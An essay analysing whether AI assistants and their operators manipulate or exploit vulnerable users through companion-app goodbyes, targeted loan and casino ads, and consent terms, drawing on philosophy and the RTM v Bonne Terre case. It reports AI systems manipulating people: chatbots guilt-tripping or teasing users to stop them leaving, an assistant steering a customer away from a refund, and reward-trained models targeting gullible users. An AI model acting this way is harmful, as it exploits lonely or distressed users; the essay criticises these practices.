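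In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who received a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed for 42 seconds when it appealed to guilt by saying it existed solely for them and begging them not to go.

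Neither guilt nor enjoyment seemed to account for any of this extra engagement. Participants' ratings suggested that they were curious when the character hinted at one more thing, and that the needier or more controlling replies made them angry, which led them to write back in protest. Many people also kept replying out of politeness, and about three-quarters of those who wrote again after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave. But these participants were paid and had just met the character. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually needs an established relationship, so it may be much more effective at keeping a lonely person in a conversation with a companion they have talked to every night for a year.

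The apps did not need to identify lonely users to do this, since the replies appeared after only four messages with a new account. But lonely users have the most reason to install such an app and probably find it hardest to leave. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbyes also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was coercive or needy. A company that optimises its app for session length would see the extra minutes immediately but the lost customers only later.

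## Whether using a vulnerability to sell is manipulation or exploitation

Many people would call it manipulative for a companion app to beg a lonely user not to leave, and exploitative for an assistant to promote payday loans to someone who cannot pay the rent. The two words describe different wrongs, and a seller can commit either without the other. The main moral argument against selling through a vulnerability covers both:

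1. The assistant treats the user as having a condition that weakens their judgement or their power to refuse.
2. The sales act works at least partly through that condition.
3. Influence that works in this way subverts the user's judgement or takes unfair advantage of them.
4. Such influence is wrong even if the user ends up no worse off.

Therefore the assistant should not do it.

A sales act can be choosing an ad, wording a pitch, setting a price, or trying to keep someone in the conversation. In practice the duty falls on the operator, which decides what the assistant may do.

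### Manipulation

A lender persuades the tenant if it states what the loan costs and lets them weigh that against paying the rent late. It coerces them if it threatens to ruin them unless they borrow, because the threat leaves them no alternative they could reasonably accept. It deceives them if it hides a fee to make the loan look cheaper than it is. Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion.

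*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. People can take a seller's attempt to sway them into account only if they know about it. The paper gives the example of a martini lover who ought not to drink. Friends who openly parade martinis in front of this person are tempting them but not manipulating them. Friends who secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that the drinker will see them and stay sober, are manipulating them, even though the drinker would approve of the result.

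Outsiders can rarely tell whether a hidden influence changed a particular decision, so Susser and colleagues concentrate on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Such practices are hidden, exploit a weakness in how someone decides, and target particular people. Only being hidden is essential, but closer targeting makes the practice more worrying. They conclude that targeting ads at insecure teenagers, which Facebook denies having done, would be manipulative beyond any doubt by this standard.

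Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, looks instead at the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. He holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and emotions should suit the situation, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of one of these standards. On this account, an ad that makes the tenant's panic worse than the landlord's call warrants is manipulative even if nothing about it is hidden. In 2025 Noggle extended the theory to pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgement.

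The two theories differ on some versions of the case of the former gambler. Suppose a casino ad stated openly that it had appeared because the user once mentioned quitting. On the hidden-influence theory, this would be temptation, not manipulation. Susser and colleagues accept the same verdict about an employee who openly tries to make a rival, a recovering alcoholic, relapse. On Noggle's later theory, both are manipulation if the target gives in against their better judgement. The open casino ad seems worse than the secret articles about calories, so hiddenness cannot be the only thing that matters morally. But a casino is unlikely to include such a notice. Without it, the user would have little reason to connect the ad with a remark from weeks ago, and the ad would count as manipulation on both theories.

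### Exploitation

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that a deal can be exploitative even when it benefits both sides. If a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water, the hiker lives and the seller makes a large profit, yet the price seems plainly unfair.

It is surprisingly hard to explain why the seller is exploiting the hiker. An uneven split of the benefits doesn't explain it. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, the hiker gets about 99.9% of the total benefit, so by that standard the hiker would be exploiting the seller.

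Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped the modern debate, proposed that a fair price is the one a competitive market would produce if neither side took special advantage of the other's situation or limited capacity to decide. John Locke had a similar idea in 1661. He thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in one with normal supplies, provided that buyers could afford it. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100.

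Locke's distinction applies to loans. A lender that charges all high-risk borrowers more is like the corn merchant, and one that raises the price because software has inferred that this tenant is desperate is like the anchor seller.

Not everyone accepts the market as the standard. Kuyumcuoğlu notes in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that the philosopher Ruth Sample finds Wertheimer's criterion conservative. Sample thinks exploiters fail to respect people when they treat an unmet basic need as an opportunity for profit. Robert Goodin similarly describes exploitation as playing for advantage where that is inappropriate, in breach of a duty to protect the vulnerable, however they became vulnerable.

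Wertheimer's theory gives clearer guidance about prices, and Goodin's about timing and wording. If a lender offers the tenant a loan at a competitive rate but waits until the tenant is most frightened, comparing prices would reveal nothing wrong. But Goodin's theory suggests that a seller who has found someone at their weakest should stop pressing, whatever the price.

Some philosophers object that people who cause their own difficulties have less claim to this protection. If others always had to soften the results of reckless choices, people could take risks at others' expense. A moderate version of this view allows a seller to charge such people more, within limits. The objection is weak when applied to someone who has stopped gambling, because the casino would be profiting from the problem they are trying to overcome.

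### The friend and the rescuer

Suppose you have slept badly for weeks and ask a friend which mattress to buy. She recommends a good one, and you pay the normal price. Later you learn that the shop secretly pays her £100 for each customer she sends. On the hidden-influence theory, she manipulated you because she let you go on assuming that her advice was for your sake. This is true even if you would have bought the same mattress anyway, since Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation interferes with how a person decides, whatever they choose. But she did not exploit you in Wertheimer's sense, because the price was fair.

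Suppose you are drowning, and the only boat owner nearby offers to save you for $100,000. He hides nothing, and you are thinking clearly when you accept. On the hidden-influence theory, he has not manipulated you, but many people would say he took unfair advantage of you. If he had a duty to save you anyway, his threat to leave you in the water may also be coercion.

An assistant that hides a paid endorsement in its own answer is like the friend, while a seller that sets its price by how desperate the tenant is resembles the boat owner. A labelled ad differs from both because the user can see that someone paid for it. But if the system chooses that ad based on the user's distress, the operator is like a friend who gives you honest advice, then takes a fee to decide which salesman to let into the room, based on what you just told her.

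### Mistaken inferences and systems without intentions

Inferences about vulnerability are often false, and if the person has no such condition, a pitch cannot work through it.

Premise 1, however, concerns how the assistant treats the user. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined an attempt to manipulate as an attempt to influence someone by deception or by playing on a "supposed weakness". A salesman who calls a widow the day after the funeral because he expects her to be confused has tried to manipulate her, even if she is thinking clearly. Exploitation, by contrast, normally requires an actual gain, so he has not exploited her if she hangs up.

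Cases where nobody intended to use the weakness are harder. Susser and colleagues think manipulation has to be intentional, but an ad system can learn from clicks to show loan offers to frightened people without anyone having planned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to deal with such cases. One is to say that manipulation needs no intention. Michael Klenk, for instance, defines it as influence exerted without regard to whether it reveals good reasons to the person. Other options are to say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or to blame the designer for taking too little care.

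A system built only to increase clicks seems best described as careless. Its operator may not want to target frightened people, but it has chosen a measure that counts a panicked click the same as a considered one. Benjamin Ferguson's theory of exploitation leads to a similar conclusion. He holds that someone exploits another person when they gain unfairly from that person and believe, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs that person. Published experiments show that training on a reward can produce a model that singles out gullible users. An operator that trains on clicks or purchases therefore ought to check for this effect, and can't use its failure to check as an excuse.

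Premise 1 also faces an objection about respect for people's choices. *Phishing for Phools*, by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, describes many sales practices as manipulative. The writer Sarah Skwire replied that critics may call a choice manipulated merely because they consider it irrational, and then use that label to override the choices of people outside the elite. A tenant who takes an expensive loan to avoid eviction, for example, may be choosing sensibly.

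Skwire's objection is a good reason not to assume that poor people have poor judgement. But premise 1 does not depend on that assumption, because a condition may weaken someone's power to refuse rather than their judgement. For example, the hiker in the desert reasons well but still has to pay.

### Relevance or weakness

A sleep product shown to someone who sleeps badly may sell because it is useful. If so, the argument fails at premise 2, at least on a sensible reading. If premise 2 covered every sale that depends on a need, premise 3 would imply that it is wrong to sell a hungry person a sandwich at the usual price, an example the philosopher Richard Arneson also uses. Premise 2 must therefore mean that the sale depends on impaired judgement or a lack of alternatives, not just on the need.

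To tell whether an ad works through relevance or depends on a weakness, we can ask whether the same person, with the same need but without the weakness, would still buy. The ad works through relevance if someone with insomnia would still buy the course of therapy at the same price on a calm afternoon, with the free options listed beside it, or if a tenant would still choose the loan after seeing a credit union's offer. It depends on the weakness if the sale would happen only at four in the morning, or only while the cheaper loan was out of sight. Often both will contribute, and an operator could estimate how much each does by delaying the ad until the next day for a random half of users and comparing how many in each group buy.

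A mattress can be advertised to the sleeper with low mood with or without using the vulnerability. An ordinary mattress ad is a relevant, if not very helpful, response to a question about sleep. But if the system picks out users who write as if they were depressed and promises that the mattress will make them feel like themselves again, it is selling relief from a problem that no mattress can treat.

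The defence that an ad is relevant to the user fails completely for the former gambler. A casino ad is relevant to them only because they have a history of gambling, and they have already decided to resist their interest in it. If a contextual system accidentally shows them the ad when they ask for weekend ideas, it has not treated them as vulnerable, so premise 1 is false. The ad may still harm them as much as a deliberate one would, which is a reason to filter such ads but does not mean that the system manipulated them.

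In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the airline assistant steered a customer who was short of money away from a refund and towards a smaller voucher. Relevance cannot explain this either, because the refund would have met the customer's need better.

### Ordinary advertising

Television ads for perfume play on loneliness, and insurance ads play on fear. If society accepts these, condemning an assistant for doing something similar may seem inconsistent. But economists and philosophers disagree about how manipulative ordinary advertising is. In 1958 John Kenneth Galbraith compared consumers to people beset by demons that make them crave silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience. In 1997 Michael Phillips argued from empirical evidence that some advertising does manipulate people, but that critics greatly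 overestimate its power.

Replying that the perfume ad is wrong too would make the argument much harder to accept, and an appeal to emotion is not always manipulative. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets, for example, work through fear and disgust, but smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there, and the danger is real.

A more convincing argument is that an assistant differs from ordinary advertising. Susser and colleagues observe that billboards and television ads often aim at weaknesses almost everyone shares, while online targeting can reach weaknesses specific to one person. People also find it easier to guard against an ad when they know why they are seeing it. Viewers know that a perfume ad flatters everyone. A tenant can learn from a label that somebody paid for a loan ad in a chat, but not that the system waited to show it until they sounded frightened.

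Susser and colleagues also discuss a similar case, in which Uber sent drivers messages urging them to keep working just as they tried to log off. They conclude that these messages were not manipulative, because the messages were neither hidden nor significantly targeted. But Susser and colleagues would worry about manipulation if Uber secretly timed such messages to when a driver's bills were due. A loan ad held back until the landlord has called is secretly timed in the same way.

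People may also be less on their guard in a chat. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop for queer people who work in AI, four of whom examined a hypothetical chatbot funded by personalised ads. These four worried that people share intimate details assuming they are confidential, and then cannot tell whether a recommendation serves them or an advertiser. Their examples included casino promotions for people who mention gambling problems and predatory loans for people in debt. Because the chatbot was hypothetical, the workshop provides no evidence of how common such ads are. Separating ads from answers, as OpenAI does, reduces confusion about recommendations but does not tell users why they see a particular ad.

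The fact that some ads will reach frightened people by chance does not entitle a seller to seek those people out. The seller might reply that every ad has to appear at some moment and use some wording, so a few frightened people will always see one at a bad time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented, with the example of a crowded train. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

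The line between ordinary and manipulative advertising is blurred. Shlomo Cohen argues that no sharp boundary separates manipulation from other influence, and that manipulation is not even typically bad, because small amounts of it make social life easier. This is a good reason not to object to every ad that appeals to a vulnerability. An ad for running shoes shown in January to people who feel guilty about Christmas is hardly manipulation. Premise 3 is most convincing when the targeting is hidden, aimed at one person, and based on a serious vulnerability.

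### Manipulation that does no harm

Most philosophers think that manipulation can be wrong even when it does no harm. Otherwise, showing that nudges help people would end the debate about them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, regard the damage to autonomy as deeper than any financial loss. In their longer article, they borrow T. M. Scanlon's example of wanting to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. People care about making their own decisions as well as the results.

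Sarah Buss disputes the claim that manipulation undermines autonomy. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since falling in love often involves a good deal of it. Her argument shows that people welcome some kinds of manipulation, but they may still object to a lender that secretly studies their fears, and they are unlikely to welcome a sales pitch timed to a panic attack.

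Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow from premise 4 without a further step. Many philosophers think that the wrong in manipulation counts against an act but that other reasons can outweigh it. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is may be justified. An operator's wish to earn a few more cents per ad doesn't outweigh that wrong. It is a separate question whether the benefits of well-chosen offers could ever do so.

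### How can a deal be worse than no deal?

The most difficult challenge to premise 4 concerns exploitation. What Wertheimer calls the nonworseness claim holds that a deal cannot be morally worse than no deal if both sides benefit, both consent, nobody else suffers, and the seller had a right not to deal at all. We do not usually blame people who stay at home after a hurricane, so by this reasoning we should not blame someone who drives in with generators and sells them at a high price to people who are glad to have them.

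Suppose the tenant is £300 short and will owe a £60 late fee if the rent does not arrive on time. A lender offers £300 for a month for a £50 charge, although lenders in a competitive market would charge £20 for the same loan. The tenant is £10 better off than without a loan, and the lender makes a profit. According to the nonworseness claim, the lender has acted no worse than if it had ignored the tenant.

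*Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* notes that Wertheimer himself rejects the nonworseness claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most theorists of exploitation doubt it. One reply is to compare the deal with a fair one instead of with no deal. The tenant is £10 better off than with no loan but £30 worse off than with a fair loan. This explains how a deal can be unfair to someone who gains from it, but not why unfair help should be worse than no help.

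A second reply succeeds, because a right to refuse a deal does not include a right to make it on any terms one likes. A shopkeeper who is free to close on Sundays still may not open and charge blind customers double, even if they would rather pay double than find the shop closed. Likewise, the lender did not have to offer the tenant a loan, but once it did, the terms had to be fair.

One can also accept the nonworseness claim and conclude that neglect may be worse than we thought, rather than that exploitation is less bad. *Exploitation, Social Justice*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, suggests this and quotes the economist Joan Robinson's remark that being exploited by capitalists is nothing compared with the misery of not being exploited at all. On this view, an operator that removes the loan ad but offers the tenant no other help deserves little credit.

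The claim often does not apply to assistants because its conditions are not met. If the tenant has to extend the loan for a second month at the same price, the loan costs £100, and paying the late fee would have been better. If the lender relied on hidden influence, the tenant's consent is also open to doubt. Without the ad, the assistant would still have been advising the tenant on how to get through the month, and the tenant might have followed its suggestion of free debt counselling.

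*Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* argues that one can consistently think an exploitative deal is wrong and still think that outsiders should allow it. A ban on expensive loans doesn't provide the rent money the tenant lacks, and it may leave the tenant with no loan at all.

Wertheimer's work offers two arguments for intervening anyway. First, people may accept an unfair deal because they do not know a better one exists, which is quite likely for someone who has never heard of credit unions. Second, a seller with no competitors may lower its price if it cannot charge an unfair one, as the boat owner probably would if the law capped his fee. An assistant's operator has similar control over the ad space below its answers. If the operator excludes lenders that overcharge, the space goes to the next bidder, who may charge less. This would not help if every lender were already charging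 as little as it could.

### Which of the six uses the argument covers

The argument does not rule out using an inferred vulnerability to protect the user. Withholding a casino ad sells nothing, and suggesting that a user see a doctor about their sleep gives them a reason they can consider for themselves. The operator should make such suggestions openly, though, because under Susser and colleagues' theory, hidden steering is manipulation even when it is for the person's own good.

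Offering a paid product that meets the need is also acceptable if the person would still want it when calm and aware of the alternatives. The insomnia course and the credit union loan can pass this test, but a casino ad shown to the former gambler cannot, nor can a product the assistant recommends only because someone secretly paid for it.

The argument applies most clearly when a seller times or words a pitch to fit a buyer's weakness. This is manipulation even if the product is good and the price is fair, whereas basing the price on that weakness is exploitation even if the seller is completely open about it.

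Keeping someone talking or subscribed is a mixed case. A user who returns because the answers are useful has no reason to complain. But a companion character that pleads with a lonely user to stay is pressuring them openly, so Susser and colleagues might not call it manipulation, while Noggle would if the user stayed against their own better judgement. Either way, the operator is making money from the user's loneliness, and Goodin's theory gives a good reason to call that exploitation.

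Storing or sharing an inference does not by itself influence anyone, so the argument applies only once somebody uses the inference to sell. An objection to storing or sharing it would have to rest on privacy or on what the user agreed to when they started the chat.

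## Whether consent can make it acceptable

When people start using an assistant, they agree to terms that usually cover ads and the use of their data. If that agreement is valid, the operator can argue that it wrongs nobody by acting on what it infers. Consent often makes an act permissible that would otherwise be wrong. Surgery, for example, is an assault unless the patient has agreed to it. In 1996 the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this power the moral magic of consent.

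Consent is a better defense against an accusation of manipulation than against one of exploitation. If a smoker asks a friend to frighten her whenever she reaches for a cigarette, she has chosen the friend's influence and it isn't hidden from her. But a drowning man who promises a boat owner $100,000 to rescue him also consents, and the price is still unfair. So even if a tenant has validly agreed to see loan offers, it is still wrong for a lender to charge more because the tenant is desperate.

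### Four conditions

Consent is valid if people know what they are agreeing to, are free to refuse, are able to decide, and can change their minds later. In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that online consent goes wrong when people agree without understanding, under pressure, or without the capacity to decide. They think consent works best when companies ask for it rarely, when the possible harm is vivid, and when people have reason to take the question seriously. An assistant's sign-up screen may meet the first condition, but it rarely makes the harm vivid or gives people reason to take the question seriously.

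The hardest condition for an operator to meet is that users know what they are agreeing to. Someone who accepts "personalised ads" probably expects ads for products like hiking boots, not a system that estimates how close they are to panic. A British tribunal considered a similar problem in 2021. Subscribers to Leave.EU's pro-Brexit newsletter had agreed to receive information that Leave.EU felt might interest them, and it then sent them insurance offers. The tribunal held that their consent was neither specific nor informed, because they had no indication that they were signing up for anything but a newsletter.

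A longer notice would not entirely solve this. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, describes a transparency paradox in which a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, and hardly anyone reads a complete one. With inferred vulnerabilities, the operator may not know the details either. If an ad system has learned from clicks to show loan offers to frightened people, and nobody has checked for this, the operator can't ask users to agree to it.

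Refusing also means giving up Meta AI, accepting fewer messages from ChatGPT or paying for a plan without ads. This is not coercion, since nobody is entitled to a free assistant, and for many people a free one with ads is better than none. But a monthly fee matters most to someone in the tenant's position, so the people with the most to lose from predatory loan ads are also the least able to pay to avoid them. An operator could remove most of the pressure to consent by letting people accept ordinary ads and refuse those that draw on their health, debts or addictions, without losing any messages.

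Capacity is narrower than good judgement. Doctors usually assess capacity by asking whether a patient can understand the relevant facts, appreciate how those facts apply to their own life, reason about the options and express a choice. Most people with depression or debts can do all four, and it would be insulting to assume otherwise. But a condition can distort one kind of decision and leave the rest intact. A person with a gambling problem may be able to choose a mortgage and still be unable to think clearly about a free bet.

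Withdrawing consent stops future ads but may not undo what has already happened. A lender that recorded a user's visit from a debt-related ad keeps that record, and changing a setting does not remove the effect of the user's clicks on a model already trained on them. Refusing consent also offers limited protection, because if enough people share their data, a company can infer the same things about those who don't, as Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum pointed out in 2014. For example, developers need volunteers to train a model that detects depression, but they can then use it on people who didn't volunteer.

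### RTM v Bonne Terre

In one English case, two courts have disagreed about how far a vulnerability can undermine consent. The claimant, anonymised as RTM, was a problem gambler who had recovered by early 2019. He sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming over its profiling and marketing in the two years before that. SBC News (2025) reported that he lost £45,000 with the company over a decade.

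According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, an article on the trial, the company kept about 500 continually updated data points on each customer's behaviour. Its models classed RTM as a "high-value" customer, and it marketed to him accordingly. The company had a safeguard that stopped marketing to people at high risk, but its financial triggers were too high for a man of his means to reach, even when he was spending everything he could get. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk of harm.

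In April 2017, RTM closed the company's cookie banner by pressing "accept and close". The company's records showed that he opted in to marketing that July, but he did not remember doing so. In April 2018, shortly before new European data rules took effect, he scrolled through revised terms and a privacy notice, ticked the boxes saying he had read and accepted them, and left his marketing preferences unchanged. He said that if he ticked anything, it was to make the material go away.

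In January 2025 the High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, ruled that this was not valid consent. She asked what RTM had understood and wanted, whether any gap in his understanding was his own free choice, and what evidence the company had. A customer who can easily read a notice and decides not to has still made a choice, and the law can hold them to it. RTM's failure to engage was different, in her view, because it came from the craving to gamble. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Autonomy and assisted dying / suicide* quotes her as writing that "Personal autonomy is not an all-or-nothing thing". She thought the 2018 process was good enough for the company to assume that most customers had chosen freely, but RTM had shown that he had not. She called it perhaps "a fine balance", and held that both the marketing and the use of cookies for it were unlawful.

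The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 21 April 2026. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, Lord Justice Warby (2026) held, with the agreement of the other two judges, that the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the customer did something that signalled agreement, and that the signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A court decides those points from what passed between the two sides and the general structure of their relationship, and whether the particular customer was vulnerable is irrelevant.

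Warby relied partly on the wording of the legislation, which defines consent as an "indication" of someone's wishes, meaning an outward act. His other reasons were practical. Under the High Court's test, even a company with an excellent process would break the law whenever a customer had an addiction it could not detect. The same would apply to a company that sold alcohol, or to one whose customer ticked the box at gunpoint. Warby also objected that the judge had measured the quality of RTM's consent on a scale with no clear units or threshold.

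The Court of Appeal decided that at least part of the case must go back to the High Court, where RTM can still argue that the company processed his data unfairly. On 28 September the Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on part of his case. The summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists whether consent is purely objective as the first of three issues, but does not specify which the court will hear.

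### When the company knows

A customer who ticks a box at gunpoint has not really consented, but a company that cannot see the gun has done nothing wrong by relying on the tick. The Court of Appeal ruled on what companies must be able to prove. It did not find that RTM had chosen freely in any deeper sense, and Warby left Parliament to decide whether problem gamblers need more protection.

The excuse also depends on the operator not knowing that the user is vulnerable. An operator that shows the tenant a loan ad because its software detects panic cannot claim that it could not have known about the panic. More accurate inferences make the targeting more valuable, but they also weaken the operator's reason for trusting the user's consent. Nor can the operator reply that such inferences are often wrong, because if it considers a 30% chance that someone is depressed enough to sell on, it should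 also consider that chance a reason for caution.

The betting company and the data regulator both argued in the Court of Appeal that consent might fail if a company knew, or ought to have known, that a customer had a gambling problem. Warby refused to build this into the definition of consent, because courts would then have to investigate two states of mind instead of one. But he suggested other ways to reach a similar result. If a customer tells the company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose, their agreement might not count as unambiguous. It might also be unfair to process a customer's data when the company knew or should have known that something had overborne their will.

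These routes suit assistants better than bookmakers, because people often tell assistants about their afflictions. They also give operators a reason not to check whether users are vulnerable. Tupikova (2026) reports in *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* that in November 2026 the High Court rejected a claim by the family of Luke Ashton, who had died by suicide, and refused to turn the gambling regulator's code into a duty of care. Evans (2026), in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, writes that the ruling narrows the circumstances in which an operator counts as having known of a customer's disorder. If only actual knowledge creates duties, the legally safest system for an operator learns from users' clicks without recording why they click, although failing to check does not excuse the operator morally.

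If users consented at sign-up, months earlier and while calm, their choice was not impaired when they made it. But that consent lets a seller target them later, when they are least able to withdraw it. People who foresee a weak moment usually ask others to protect them from it, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Few users would agree to be targeted at such a moment if the sign-up screen described it plainly.

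### What people expect

Nissenbaum's own theory gives consent a smaller role. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy means the appropriate flow of information, and that what is appropriate depends on the setting, a view she calls contextual integrity. Describing a flow means specifying whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it passes. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem in confidence expects the doctor to tell a specialist. If the doctor tells the patient's employer instead, the flow violates the patient's privacy, even though only the recipient has changed.

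A tenant who tells an assistant about their arrears does so on the understanding that it will use the information to help them. If the operator's ad system then uses it to match the tenant with a lender, the information has moved from a setting meant for help to one meant for sales, even if it never leaves the company's servers. The inference also adds an estimate of how frightened the tenant is, which the tenant never provided.

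Nissenbaum treats established expectations as only a starting point. A new practice that breaks them is justified only if it serves the purposes of the setting at least as well. Targeted loan ads would therefore not become acceptable merely because every assistant had carried them for ten years and users had come to expect them. People seek advice to solve a problem, and a frightened tenant who has learned to hide rent arrears from an assistant will get worse advice.

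What users expect today is only partly clear. In a 2009 survey by Joseph Turow and colleagues, 66% of American adults said they did not want ads tailored to their interests, and the share rose to between 73% and 86% when the interviewers described common ways of collecting the data. People's behaviour shows less opposition to tailoring, since the Facebook users who saw ads meant for somebody else spent less time on the site. The two findings are compatible, because people can like relevant ads and dislike the tracking behind them. Neither finding is about what people expect when they confide in a chatbot. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research in which many users believed that health-privacy law protects their chats. That law does not cover most assistants, so consent that rests on this mistake is not informed.

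Kwesi and colleagues surveyed 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support about how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to do so. Being able to delete conversations or accounts increased willingness most. Opting out of model training and processing chats on the user's own device increased it less, partly because people found these controls hard to understand. Many doubted that the controls would work as promised, or that deleting a chat would also remove what the company had inferred from it. The scenarios were hypothetical, but the doubt about inferences is reasonable.

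Controls can also backfire. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Laura Brandimarte and colleagues found that people with more control over publishing their personal information revealed more of it, even when strangers were more likely to see it. A prominent consent switch might likewise encourage users to tell an assistant more, giving the ad system more information to use.

An assistant's manner has a similar effect. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. Most did not believe that a chatbot could share their feelings or care about them, but they still told it more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, because it seemed to understand their situation in depth and was useful. Reminding users that they are talking to software would therefore do little to make them more careful.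 The interviews cannot show how large the effect is, since everyone in the sample had already perceived empathy from a chatbot and the study had no comparison group. Earlier experiments that Cao and colleagues review had similar results. For example, people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether advertising makes people hold back when they talk to assistants. The closest evidence is Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's finding that people made fewer Google searches on sensitive subjects after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance, but ads are much less frightening than government surveillance. OpenAI could probably find out, because ChatGPT's ads reached different countries in different months. It could compare how often users mentioned debts or illness before and after the ads arrived, with countries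 still without ads as a control. If users mentioned these subjects just as often, that could mean that they accept the ads or that they have not understood how the ads work.

### Adviser, shop or search engine

What users should expect of an assistant depends on whether it is more like a search engine, a salesperson or an adviser. Search engines have always sold ads based on what people type, and someone who searches for "payday loans" is not surprised to see ads for them. Shop customers know the salesperson wants a sale, so they keep their finances to themselves. People tell an adviser far more, because good advice depends on knowing their circumstances, and they expect the adviser not to use that information against them.

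An assistant can be all three within ten minutes, so classifying the whole product as one of them settles little. It makes more sense to consider each request. Asking for a comparison of mattresses is like visiting a shop, and a labelled ad fits there. The tenant who asks how to get through the month and the person who describes weeks of bad sleep are both seeking advice. The former gambler's request for weekend ideas is closer to a search, but they mentioned the gambling in an earlier, more confidential conversation. Using that remark to choose a casino ad would take something said in confidence into a different setting.

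If an assistant sometimes acts as an adviser, the law could give it an adviser's duties. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, who must put the interests of the people who rely on them ahead of their own. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin proposed a similar status for online companies that collect personal data. Users depend on these companies, cannot see what they do, and trust them because the companies invite that trust. Under Balkin's proposal, the companies' duties would be more limited than a doctor's. They could still make money from data, but not by winning people's trust and then using the data against them. Richards and Hartzog go further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Their proposed duty would forbid companies to design products or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people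 who trust them.

Lina Khan and David Pozen argue against the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They imagine a doctor whose main income comes from helping businesses market to patients, and doubt that a promise of loyalty would make anyone trust such a doctor. Company directors, they argue, already owe duties to shareholders, who want the ad revenue. A duty to users would either be too weak to withstand this pressure or so strict that it ended the business model, in which case lawmakers should regulate the business model directly. Khan and Pozen also fear that calling companies fiduciaries would reassure people and distract from remedies such as breaking up dominant companies.

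Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a statutory duty to users would take priority. That answers the legal objection, but the company would still earn more each time it interpreted its duty loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against other interests, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. Khan and Pozen's objection is strong against a general promise of loyalty from a company that makes its money from targeted ads, but much weaker against a specific duty, such as never choosing an ad based on a user's distress. An outsider could test whether the company kept that duty by varying the signs of distress and comparing the ads.

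Consent can still matter under a duty of loyalty, because a client can agree to some conflicts of interest after a full explanation. A lawyer may sometimes act for two people whose interests differ if both agree in writing. Other conflicts are so serious that the rules forbid the lawyer to act even if the clients agree. Rules for assistants could follow the same pattern, allowing some uses of a vulnerability if the user consents and forbidding others regardless.

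### A user who asks for loan offers

Suppose the tenant writes, "I'm £300 short until payday. Show me loans I could get." They have disclosed the problem themselves, they know what they are asking for, and they can ignore the results. Refusing to show them any loans would be patronising and might send them somewhere worse. The operator may earn money from the offers as long as it labels them and the answer also mentions cheaper options, such as a credit union or an agreement with the landlord.

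The tenant has asked to see loans, but has not agreed to a price based on their desperation or to an ad worded to increase their panic. The request should also expire once payday has passed. The operator has no reason to treat it as permission for loan ads next month, when the tenant may be trying to stay out of debt.

A switch in the settings marked "use my financial situation to show me relevant offers" is much weaker evidence of what someone wants. The user may have turned it on a year ago, before they had any debts, and "relevant" could mean either a cheaper loan or the one they are most likely to accept in a panic. An operator could partly fix this by asking again when the situation arises, naming the kind of offer and explaining who pays.

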